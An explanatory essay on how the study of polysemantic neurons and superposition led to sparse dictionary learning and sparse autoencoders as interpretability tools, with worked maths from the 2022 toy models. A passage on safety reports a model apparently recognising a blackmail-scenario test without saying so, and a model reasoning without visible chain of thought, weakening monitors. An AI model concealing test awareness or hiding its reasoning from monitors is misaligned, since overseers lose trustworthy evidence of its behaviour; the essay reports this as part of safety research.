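# How the discovery of superposition led to sparse dictionary learning as a safety tool

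## Neurons, features and dictionary learning

In superposition, a layer of a neural network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns, so examining neurons one at a time reveals little. Sparse dictionary learning is a mathematical method for separating these overlapping patterns. Since about 2023, researchers have applied one form of it, the sparse autoencoder, to language models, partly to understand them and partly in the hope of detecting dangerous behaviour from their internal activity. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks.

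Engineers choose a neural network's architecture and training procedure, but they don't write the rules it follows. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are billions of numbers in a large language model, until the outputs are good. Interpretability research exists to find out how those numbers turn an input into an output.

### Neurons, layers and directions

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It multiplies each number it receives from earlier in the network by a weight set during training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the list of one layer's activations on a given input is a vector. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues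 (2023) studied a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons, so each piece of text the model processes yields a vector of 512 numbers.

Image models contain neurons that respond to curves and little else. Researchers call such neurons monosemantic, and they call neurons that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. One neuron in the model that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so an observer can learn very little from its high activation.

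The alternative is to look for patterns across neurons. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, and the usual assumption is that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. The term is loosely defined, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three working definitions without firmly committing to any. The best-known evidence that features are directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

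When several features are present at once, their directions add up, each in proportion to its strength. Suppose a layer has two neurons. Let the direction for "this text is French" be (0.8, 0.6) and the direction for "this text is about cooking" be (−0.6, 0.8). (The example lets activations go negative, as they do in many layers.) A French recipe with French at strength 2 and cooking at strength 1 then produces

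2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.0, 2.0).

Neither neuron represents French or cooking alone. Anyone who knows the two directions can recover each feature's strength by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching entry in that feature's direction and adding the results: 1.0 × 0.8 + 2.0 × 0.6 = 2 for French, and 1.0 × (−0.6) + 2.0 × 0.8 = 1 for cooking. Neither feature affects the other's result because the two directions are at right angles.

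Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles. If the layer also represents "this is a legal text" along (0, 1), an ordinary English contract with strength 1 on that feature will also read as French at 0.6 and as cooking at 0.8. These false signals are called interference, and they are the drawback of superposition. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, the interference between each pair of features can be far lower, because a high-dimensional space has many directions that are almost at right angles.

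Parts of this picture are in dispute. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some features, such as those shaped like a circle, need more than one dimension, so a single direction would capture only part of them. Bricken and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in models they had trained to have no superposition, so a polysemantic neuron does not by itself prove superposition. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire goes much further, arguing that the polysemantic neurons of the early models had mostly fixable causes other than superposition. He estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of "neuron poles", his unit of count, have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, reports reactions to Cammarata's work that range from comparisons with the most famous papers in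 the field to indifference from specialists, and himself calls it solid but in some ways overstated. The case for looking past neurons was strong enough in 2022 to set the direction of the research, but it weakens if Cammarata is right about large models.

### What reading activations could do for safety

The standard way to check an AI system is to watch what it does. This may not be enough, mainly because a system could learn to deceive, which would corrupt the outputs a tester relies on. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, raises this worry in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) and compares such testing to finding terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. In the long run, he hopes for a "brain scan" that would detect a tendency to lie or seek power, along with weak points that a malicious user could exploit.

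The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a model that may have recognised a safety test without saying so. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic put it in a scenario in which it learns that an engineer who is having an affair plans to shut it down. The model declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, and its written reasoning never mentioned that the scenario might be a test. A tool that translates activations into English (a different tool from the sparse autoencoder) produced phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Across 16 evaluations, the tool's measure of test recognition exceeded 5% in ten, while the recognition the model stated in words stayed near zero in most. Such translations can be wrong, but if they are even roughly right, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how the model will behave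 elsewhere.

Monitoring models by reading their written reasoning may be getting harder. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a human or an automated monitor to read.

The simplest tool for looking inside a network is the linear probe, a classifier trained on activations with labelled examples of one concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example that averages a three-neuron network's activations on material about cats and treats the result, something like (0.8, 0, 0.35), as the cat direction. Probes take little compute, but somebody has to think of the concept first and collect examples of it. A probe can also succeed without the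 network having the feature. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, imagines a network with a separate neuron for every coloured shape: red circle, red square, blue circle and so on. A probe for "red" would work perfectly well on it, though the network has no separate feature for red.

Dictionary learning needs no labels. It produces a long list of directions, and people or other AI models then try to work out what each one means, so the list can in principle contain a concept that nobody thought to look for. Most of the hoped-for safety uses build on this. Feature enumeration aims for a complete list, which would let researchers make claims about every feature in a model. A useful but incomplete list would still let them try steering, which changes a model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening a direction while the model runs. They could also use the list in an alignment audit,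 which investigates a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, or in model diffing, which looks for internal differences between two models, or between one model before and after training.

### Sparse coding, from vision science

The method is older than any of these uses. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, two psychologists at Cornell University, were trying to explain why simple cells in the first visual area of the cortex each respond to structure at one place in the visual field, at one angle and at one scale. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* starts from the conjecture that one can describe any photograph of nature with "a small number of descriptors out of a large set".

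They wrote an image *I* as a weighted sum of basis functions φᵢ, which are small reusable picture elements, with weights aᵢ that change from image to image. In current vocabulary the full set of φᵢ is the dictionary. Their program looked for the dictionary and the weights that minimise

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ),

leaving out a scaling constant. The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over pixels. The second charges for every weight in use, and λ sets how much that matters. One of the functions they tried for S was the absolute value, and it shows why the charge favours few weights over many: the weights (1, 0) cost 1, while (0.71, 0.71), a vector of the same length, costs 1.42. Learning went back and forth. For each image the program held the dictionary fixed and found the cheapest weights, and every so often it nudged the dictionary to bring the average cost down.

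Olshausen and Field first tried this on artificial images built from known parts. The program recovered the parts, even when they overlapped. They then trained 192 functions on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest, in about 400,000 presentations. The great majority of the functions became small, oriented, edge-like patterns at various scales, much like the patterns that drive simple cells. Principal components analysis, the standard technique for summarising data, did not produce such patterns, because it requires components to be at right angles and ranks them by how much variance they capture. Most of its components did not resemble the patterns that drive any known cortical cell.

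The experiment with artificial images provides much stronger evidence than the one with photographs, because researchers could compare its results with a known right answer. For the photographs, they had only an encouraging resemblance to cells. Researchers studying language models also lack a known answer, because nobody has a list of the features a model really uses. It therefore helps to call a direction that the method finds a "learned feature" and to leave open whether the model uses it.

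The 192 functions were also fewer than the 256 pixels in a patch. But the method allowed for an overcomplete dictionary, which has more entries than the data has dimensions. Olshausen and Field (1997) studied this case in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, and it is the relevant one for superposition. Bricken and colleagues replaced the image with a layer's activation vector and looked for many more directions than neurons, with only a few active at a time. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs activations through a wide layer in which few units are active.

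### Getting more items back than there are dimensions

A layer with two neurons supplies only two numbers, but these can determine the strengths of four features if only one feature is ever active. An exercise in *Making Do with Less* (Bryan and Leise, 2013) shows this. Suppose the features have directions A (1, 0), B (0.71, 0.71), C (0, 1) and D (−0.71, 0.71). The activation vector then lies along one of these directions, so an observer can tell which feature is active and how strong it is. For instance, the vector (0, 3) is C at strength 3. B and D together, at 2.12 each, would give the same vector, but an observer who knows that only one feature is active at a time can rule that out.

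If two features are active at once, the vector no longer shows which two they are. Any of the six possible pairs can produce the vector (1, 2) at some strengths, and four can do so with positive strengths alone. So two neurons can represent four features as long as the features are rarely active together.

*From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) gives a general rule: an activation vector can be written as a combination of *k* features in at most one way if no 2*k* directions in the dictionary can cancel to zero. If two different combinations produced the same vector, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2*k* directions that cancels. Among randomly chosen directions in *n* dimensions, it takes *n* + 1 to cancel, so any combination of *n*/2 features or fewer that produces the vector is the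 sparsest one. For a layer of 512 neurons, that means up to 256 features active at once, whether the dictionary has a thousand entries or a million.

That statement assumes exact numbers and a known dictionary, and it gives no way of finding the answer. Searching for the sparsest explanation is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast on large problems. The usual workaround is to minimise the sum of the features' absolute strengths instead of the number of active features. Bryan and Leise tested this with a simulated puzzle of 100 coins, three of them counterfeit and slightly off in weight. Each weighing puts a random selection of the coins on the scale. With 20 weighings, the method identified the bad coins and the exact error in each one's weight in 980 of 1,000 trials. It never failed with 25 weighings, but it succeeded only 787 times with 15 and 141 times with 10. More counterfeits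 require more weighings. If the coins are features and the weighings are neurons, 20 neurons are nearly always enough to represent 100 features when three are active at a time.

The puzzle is easier than the real problem in one respect, because the person at the scale knows which coins are on it. A researcher studying a network has to learn both the directions and their strengths from a great many examples, as Olshausen and Field did with patches of photographs. The method also depends on features being sparse. That is plausible for language, since most text is not Korean and most Korean text is not a web request, but it remains an assumption about what a model represents.

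### When a safety use counts as planned

In hindsight, the history can seem planned, as if people worried about deceptive AI, found superposition in the way, and built the sparse autoencoder to remove it. Testing that account means asking, for each use of dictionary learning, whether someone had already stated the goal of making AI safer, proposed applying dictionary learning to a network's activations, and described the specific use, such as steering or auditing a model. Each answer counts as yes only if there is a dated text from before the result to support it.

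These questions can have different answers. Olshausen and Field had a method in 1996, but they were using it to explain the visual cortex. On 4 October 2023, Bricken and colleagues listed what a good decomposition into features would allow, including monitoring a network for a specific feature and changing its behaviour in predictable ways. For later work on monitoring or steering, the answer to the third question is therefore yes, though only in general terms. The list doesn't include auditing a model for hidden goals, so a claim that someone had planned that use needs another source.

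Later retellings are weaker evidence, even from people who were there, because their writers know which ideas worked and tend to leave out the plans that came to nothing. They can also get dates wrong. Astral Codex Ten dates the discovery that concepts map onto combinations of neurons to 2023, but Elhage and colleagues had set it out in September 2022, and they already described superposition as a hypothesis from earlier work. According to the same post, researchers learned that no neuron stands for a single concept, which Elhage and colleagues contradict. Amodei warns that his history is "inevitably colored by what I saw personally". He brings in superposition only after he and Olah had left OpenAI to found Anthropic and turned to language models, although researchers had already found polysemantic neurons in image models.

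Dated texts also have a weakness, because people do not publish everything they intend. A clear statement from before the result is good evidence of a plan, but if there isn't one, we can conclude only that nobody put a plan on record.

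## The image-model neuron that responded to both cats and cars

The polysemantic neuron that researchers cite most often is in InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, a Google image classifier that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) tried to picture what its neurons detect. According to Google Research's announcement of the article, successive layers detect edges, textures, patterns and then parts of objects.

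Their method starts from an image of random noise. A program calculates how changing each pixel would affect one neuron's activation, nudges the pixels to raise it, and repeats until a picture emerges. Photographs that activate the neuron are less precise evidence because they also contain whatever else was in the scene. But the method tends to produce a single extreme example, which can mislead. One picture suggested that a neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated several pictures at once and rewarded the program for making them different, some had no eyes, and the neuron turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it supported this finding, including one of a spoon that looked a bit like dog fur.

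The varied pictures for unit 55 in layer mixed4e showed cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert called neurons like this "strange mixtures of ideas" and suggested that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network.

The neuron appears again, as 4e:55, in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by a team at OpenAI that had spent thousands of hours studying individual neurons. The team reported that most neurons could be understood if examined closely enough. *Zoom In* distinguishes polysemantic neurons from those that respond to one thing in several forms. For example, InceptionV1 detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately over three layers, then combines them in neurons that respond to both. These neurons still have one meaning, but 4e:55 is polysemantic because it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

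Olah and colleagues said that the cats and cars have no overlooked property in common, because the generated pictures contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a subtle shared property. This visual argument is much weaker than their case for neurons that detect curves, which used seven kinds of evidence, such as testing the neurons on artificial curves and rebuilding the detector with weights set by hand. The description of 4e:55 also changed between 2017 and 2020, with foxes removed and cat legs added. Still, it's hard to name anything that whiskers and car fronts share and most other objects lack, so the claim is probably right.

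### A car detector that dissolves into dog detectors

The more important evidence in the essay is about a different neuron, a clean car detector in InceptionV1's mixed4c layer. It activates when a patch of the image has windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that seem mainly to detect dogs, instead of giving it a dedicated neuron.

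Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and they thought it saved neurons for more important tasks. A made-up layer of four neurons shows how that could work. Each neuron detects one breed of dog, so a picture of the first breed gives the activations (1, 0, 0, 0), while a car gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A neuron in the next layer can detect cars by adding the four activations, subtracting 1 and turning any negative result into zero. This gives 1 for a car and 0 for a single dog of any breed. Another neuron can detect the first breed by subtracting the average of the other three activations from the first, which gives 1 for that breed and 0 for a car. The four neurons can therefore represent five features, but features that appear together can be mistaken for another one. For example, a picture of two dogs of the first two breeds gives (1, 1, 0, 0), which the car detector scores as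 a car.

The network had a neuron for cars alone and combined cars with dogs only in a later layer. This order persuaded Olah and colleagues that the mixing was "in some sense, deliberate". Mixed neurons would have been hard to avoid if the network could not detect cars without also processing dogs.

That rules out one explanation but doesn't show that the network benefits from the mixing. The essay reports no experiment in which the team removed the mixing to see whether accuracy fell, or trained a wider network to see whether the mixing went away. Lecomte et al. have since shown in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that mixed neurons can arise by accident even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The random weights at the start of training happen to put two features on the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. Since every layer starts from its own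 random weights, a clean car neuron in mixed4c does not rule out an accident in the next layer. However, accidental overlap explains why one neuron ends up with several features better than it explains why one feature ends up on several neurons, so the car feature is still better evidence that mixing is useful than 4e:55 is.

### Twenty-five links in one weight

The OpenAI team wanted to understand circuits, which are groups of features and the weights that connect them. When each neuron responds to a single feature, a person can read how a circuit works from its weights. For example, InceptionV1 has early, crude curve detectors that feed into later, better ones. The connecting weights are positive where the early detector matches the curve's direction at that point, and negative where it is turned the opposite way.

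Neurons with several meanings make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections. A path through three such neurons has 125 combinations of meanings. Suppose training raises the weight between two of these neurons because car fronts are good evidence for trucks. The same change also makes cat legs count as evidence for trucks and for the second neuron's four other meanings. Some of the 25 connections may be useful, while others are side effects that the rest of the network has to cancel, and it's impossible to tell which are which from the weight alone.

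*Zoom In*, published in March 2020, mentions two possible remedies. One was to "unfold" the network, turning its polysemantic neurons into pure features, and the other was to train networks that don't develop polysemantic neurons. The essay compares this to existing research on disentangling representations, but notes that this research mostly dealt with features people already knew about. It does not mention sparse coding or dictionary learning, although the acknowledgements thank Bruno Olshausen, who had helped to invent sparse coding 24 years earlier. The team argued for the work on scientific grounds, although some members also had safety aims.

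Researchers have since tried unfolding fairly literally. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) splits a mixed unit of an image model into several, each meant to respond to one concept. *DUNE* (2026) does this without changing what the network computes. For each mixed unit, the method collects images that activate it strongly, works out how much each unit in the previous layer contributed, and groups the images by their pattern of contributions. Each group becomes a subunit with its own incoming weights, and the subunits' activations add up exactly to the original. This separates the reasons a unit like 4e:55 activates. It seems less suited to the car feature, since splitting the dog detectors one at a time would leave a fragment of "car" in each, and somebody would still have to combine the fragments.

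Sparse autoencoders look for directions across a whole layer, so in principle they can find a feature that is spread over many neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied them to the model's early layers, where they split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. They also revealed curve detectors that nobody could see by examining neurons one at a time. These filled gaps in the known set, which had been the team's best-understood example.

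### Treating a network like an organism

Olah and colleagues compared interpretability to biology before cell theory. Interpretability researchers didn't agree on what to study, which methods to use or how to judge a result. Some wanted benchmarks, and others wanted studies of whether explanations help users. Olah and colleagues proposed a third approach, modeled on natural science, in which researchers make falsifiable claims about a particular network and test them. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights.

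The essay acknowledges that claims about a dozen neurons, though much easier to test than claims about a whole model, reveal much less. Explaining a whole model would mean combining a great many small claims, and the 25-link problem makes this harder at every mixed neuron. The essay also describes its larger claims as speculative. It models them on three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong. The essay's own third claim, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, rests on evidence it calls anecdotal.

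The approach explains why polysemantic neurons got so much attention. A researcher who only wants accurate classifications has no reason to care whether a neuron responds to several unrelated things, but such a neuron is an anomaly to someone trying to describe every part of the network. Elhage and colleagues later described superposition as a hypothesis that arose to explain such neurons.

### Was it a surprise?

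There was never a firm reason to expect one concept per neuron. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the expectation partly to neuroscience, where studying single neurons had been very successful, especially in the visual system. There is also a mathematical argument for it. Each artificial neuron applies its nonlinear function to its own summed input, which may encourage independent features to align with separate neurons.

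Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had already cast doubt on the idea. They compared the images that most activated single neurons with those that most activated random combinations of neurons, and both sets seemed equally meaningful. They concluded that the information lies in the whole space of activations rather than in individual neurons. One of their single neurons, in a network that recognizes handwritten digits, responded to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", a modest mixture. But their conclusion was too strong. *Feature Visualization* cites later work that found neurons interpretable more often than random combinations, and reports the same experience. Mixed neurons are puzzling because neurons are special to some extent.

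Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) described a closer precedent in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. They clustered the 1,000 images that most activated a neuron and generated a picture from each cluster. In the layers just before the output, many neurons looked like an "amalgam" of very different concepts, which they believed nobody had reported before. One seemed to combine a scuba diver with a turtle. Its top 15 images also included whales and sharks, so they wondered whether it was simply a neuron for "something underwater". They tried two more methods but couldn't settle the question. This is a good reason for caution about 4e:55, because cats and cars may also have something in common that isn't obvious.

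*Zoom In* cites Nguyen and colleagues, so the team that wrote it can hardly have thought that mixed neurons were new. They were mostly surprised to find structure they could read in the connections between neurons, which they had expected to be a mess. The paper uses the word "surprising" for what happens to the car feature after mixed4c, where the network mixes up a concept it had already separated. I think the word fits there, because this was a real discovery.

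The idea of superposition was not entirely new either. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked how a single embedding vector can serve a word with several meanings, such as "tie". Their answer was that the vector is approximately a weighted sum of one vector for each sense:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(clothing) + α₂ v(drawn match) + α₃ v(physical act) + …

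According to their theory, the weights depend on how often people use each sense. To test this, they created words whose separate meanings they already knew. They picked pairs of unrelated words, replaced both words in each pair with one invented word throughout the training text, and learned a vector for the invented word. With ten pairs, the cosine similarity between the learned vector and the predicted sum was about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. With 30,000 pairs, which replaced about 90% of the vocabulary, it was still above 0.7.

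They then used sparse coding to recover the senses, learning about 2,000 directions from 300-dimensional vectors and allowing each word to use at most five. For "tie", one direction was close to "trousers" and "blouse", another to "scoreline" and "goalless", and another to "wires" and "cables". The fifth was close to "soprano" and "baritone", apparently by mistake. They say such mistakes are common in the last direction or two.

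By 2016 researchers had used an overcomplete dictionary to separate meanings that a trained model had added together. Elhage and colleagues credit this work with the earliest reference to superposition in artificial neural networks that they know of. But it aimed to study language and did not mention safety, and it analyzed a fixed list of word vectors rather than a network's activations as it processes an input. *Zoom In* does not cite it. The researchers studying neurons that responded to unrelated things were working in parallel with those who had a suitable method for separating the meanings.

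### Mixed neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. The two are easy to confuse because *Zoom In* introduced superposition as the apparent cause of polysemantic neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition without referring to neurons. Its definition requires that the features' directions overlap and that a single procedure can still recover each feature's strength to within a set error.

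They show the difference by taking two features that each have their own neuron and rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, and rotating them back makes each neuron respond to only one feature again. The French and cooking features in the earlier example work the same way until the legal-text feature causes interference.

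Some neurons may only appear to mix concepts because of how researchers choose and label inputs. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs about different concepts can share a word. A language-model neuron that activates for neckties and for drawn football matches might be responding to the word "tie", much as the diver-and-turtle neuron might be responding to water.

These causes call for different remedies. A rotated layer needs only the right rotation, with no more directions than neurons. An accident at the start of training might require a different way of training. Only superposition requires a dictionary with more directions than the layer has neurons, and a researcher who applies one to a rotated layer could split single features into several.

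The car feature in InceptionV1 may or may not be in superposition. In the made-up layer of four neurons, it is, because each breed lies along its own neuron and the car's direction overlaps with all of them. But if InceptionV1's dog features are also spread over several neurons, they could be at right angles to the car feature, and the layer would only be rotated. Olah and colleagues reported no measurement that would settle this, and they had no list of the network's true features to check against. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues avoided that problem by training small networks on artificial features they had chosen.

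## The 2022 toy model that showed how superposition arises

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built networks small enough to show every weight in one diagram. Because they had chosen the features, they could tell from the weights how many features a network had stored and whether their directions overlapped. The networks stored more features than they had dimensions when the features were rare enough and a nonlinear step could remove the false signals caused by the overlap.

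### Compressing a list and rebuilding it

Each input to the first toy model is a list *x* of *n* numbers, one per feature. Each number is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In the main experiments the features are independent of one another. The network has to squeeze the list into *m* numbers, where *m* is smaller than *n*, and then rebuild it:

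h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a table of weights with one column per feature. Column *i*, written Wᵢ, is the direction along which the network stores feature *i*. Its length is about 1 if the network has stored the feature and 0 if it has dropped it. Multiplying by Wᵀ, the same table turned on its side, measures how far *h* extends along each feature's direction, which is how the earlier example recovered the French and cooking strengths. The bias *b* adds one adjustable number per feature. A negative bias removes small false signals, and a positive one lets the network output the average value of a feature it has dropped.

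Training adjusts W and *b* to minimise the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature *i* costs. Some features are more useful than others in real tasks too. A network that has to tell dog breeds apart gains more from detecting floppy ears than from detecting most other things.

As a control, the researchers trained the same network without the ReLU, so any difference in how the two networks behave on the same data is due to the ReLU. The linear network can do no better than principal components analysis, and it never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions.

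Elhage and colleagues designed the data to match several of their beliefs about real networks: features are sparse, outnumber the dimensions, and differ in importance. These were assumptions, so the experiment is not evidence for any of them. But the researchers did not build in how a network would respond to such data. It could reasonably have dropped the surplus features, as the linear network does.

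### Two features in one dimension

The smallest interesting case has two features and one dimension. We assume that the features are equally important and that each is active with probability *p* = 1 − S.

One option is for the features to share the dimension, with W = [1, −1] and *b* = 0. The network then stores x₁ − x₂ and rebuilds the features as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only the first feature is active, at 0.6, the network stores 0.6 and correctly returns 0.6 and 0. If only the second is active, at 0.6, it stores −0.6 and correctly returns 0 and 0.6. Errors occur only when both are active. With strengths 0.6 and 0.5, the network stores 0.1 and returns 0.1 and 0, so each feature is off by 0.5, the smaller of the two strengths.

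Both features are active with probability p². The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, and the error affects both features, so the expected loss is

p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

The other option is to give the dimension to the first feature, with W = [1, 0], and always guess the second feature's mean, p/2. The first feature then costs nothing, and the second costs its variance:

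p/3 − p²/4.

Sharing gives a lower loss than dedicating when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is about 0.003 for sharing and 0.031 for dedicating, a ninefold difference. If both features are always active, the loss is 0.333 for sharing and 0.083 for dedicating. Sparsity favors sharing because sharing causes errors only when both features are active at once, which becomes rare much faster than the features themselves do.

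Without the ReLU, sharing loses its advantage. When the first feature is 0.6, the linear network would output −0.6 for the second. Even with the best bias, the weights [1, −1] give exactly twice the loss of dedicating the dimension to one feature, at every value of p, and no other linear weights do better than dedicating it.

Sharing a dimension is less beneficial when the features differ in importance, because the more important one is reconstructed less accurately whenever both are active. If the second feature matters a tenth as much as the first, the threshold falls from p = 4/7 to p = 0.16. Elhage and colleagues mapped this trade-off by training ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and relative importance. The networks represented only the first feature, only the second, or both in the same dimension, and the borders between these regions were mostly sharp. The researchers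 called this a phase change, as when water freezes. In the equal-importance example, sharing gives the lower loss once p falls below 4/7, and the second feature's weight jumps from 0 to −1.

The threshold of 4/7 comes from comparing two fixed options, but a trained network can also choose weights in between. Tom McGrath, then at DeepMind, solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the bias, and published his result as a comment on the paper. In part of the map the best weights shift smoothly, which explains a blurry patch in the experimental results. He also found another solution for when both features are common and important. It uses W ≈ [0.71, 0.71], which stores the features' sum and returns their average for each. In the example its loss is p/3 − p²/4, the same as for dedicating, so the comparison with sharing doesn't change.

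### From five features to eighty

Sparsity had the same effect when the model had five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important as two pairs and dropped the fifth. The directions in each pair pointed opposite ways, as in the two-feature example, and the two pairs lay at right angles to each other. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

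Unlike the pairs, the pentagon produces false signals that get through the ReLU. If its directions have length 1, a feature at full strength produces a false signal of −0.81 in each of the two features across from it and +0.31 in each of its two neighbours. The ReLU removes only the negative signals. The trained network countered the positive ones with a slightly negative bias, and made its directions slightly longer to compensate, because the bias also reduced the real signals.

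The next experiment used 20 features and five dimensions. Importance fell by 30% from each feature to the next, so the last was about a thousandth as important as the first. The linear network stored the five most important features at every level of sparsity, and so did the ReLU network when features were always active. As sparsity rose, the ReLU network began to store additional features in pairs pointing in opposite directions. This started among the less important features, while the most important still had their own dimensions. In the sparsest runs, no feature had a dimension to itself. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions showed much the same pattern.

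A formula explains why the two networks differ. For a linear network on slightly simpler data, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features, and the second grows as their directions overlap. In a linear network, storing an extra feature never reduces the first sum by enough to offset the increase in the second. With a ReLU and a single feature active at strength 1, the overlap term becomes ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)². This is zero if the two directions point away from each other or if a negative bias outweighs a small positive overlap. As features become sparser, inputs with one active feature account for a larger share of the loss, so more of the overlap adds nothing to it.

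A high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many directions that are almost at right angles. But if each feature keeps the same probability of being active, adding features also raises the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues used results from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, to argue that the number of features a layer can store then grows only in proportion to its dimensions, by a factor that rises steeply with sparsity. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives a higher bound in a different theoretical setting, where a layer can store exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, even if the next layer has to read each one with a simple weighted sum. Neither result gives the number for an actual model.

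### Pairs, triangles and tetrahedra

Elhage and colleagues next made all the features equally important, with 400 features and 30 dimensions. As sparsity rose, they expected the share of a dimension that each feature received to fall smoothly. Instead it stuck at one half over a wide range, where the network stored almost everything in opposite pairs. To look at single features, they defined the dimensionality of feature *i* as

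Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The denominator counts how much all the features, including *i* itself, extend along feature *i*'s direction. In an opposite pair Dᵢ is 1/(1 + 1), or 1/2. In a pentagon the denominator is 2.5, which gives 2/5.

The trained networks' values clustered around a few such fractions: 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for an eight-cornered shape called a square antiprism. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem, the physics problem of placing electrons on a sphere so that they repel each other as little as possible. The resemblance arises because, when all the stored features matter equally, the loss reduces to a penalty on directions that are too close together, which acts like repulsion.

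The regular shapes depend on the features being alike. In one run, five features in two dimensions formed a pentagon, which became distorted as one feature was made rarer. When that feature was about two and a half times rarer than the rest, the model abruptly stopped representing it and arranged the other four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

Correlations between features matter more for real data, where fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together. In small runs, when features always occurred together, the networks placed them at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. When space was tighter still, the networks merged two such features into one direction. If features never occurred together, the networks placed them opposite each other, where the overlap does no harm.

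### Forty neurons for a hundred absolute values

Up to this point the toy networks only stored features. Their middle layer also had no ReLU of its own, so the researchers could rotate it without changing anything, and its individual dimensions had no special meaning. That makes the first model a poor guide to polysemantic neurons. A further experiment required the middle layer to compute something. Each feature could now lie between −1 and 1, and the network had to return its absolute value:

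h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

The simple solution computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), using two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution. The main runs used 100 features of declining importance and 40 neurons, enough for 20 features if no neurons were shared.

In the same architecture, making features active less often was enough to make neurons polysemantic, meaning that each represented several features. When features were active at least 30% of the time, each neuron represented a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a small number were highly polysemantic and represented features of low importance, and at 0.1%, every neuron was highly polysemantic.

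In between, clean and mixed neurons existed side by side, as they do in InceptionV1. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for a few others. Anyone who looked only at such a neuron's strongest activations would conclude that it had one meaning. So even if Cammarata is right that most neurons in a large model have one main function, the model may still rely on superposition, provided the neurons' weaker responses also carry information it uses.

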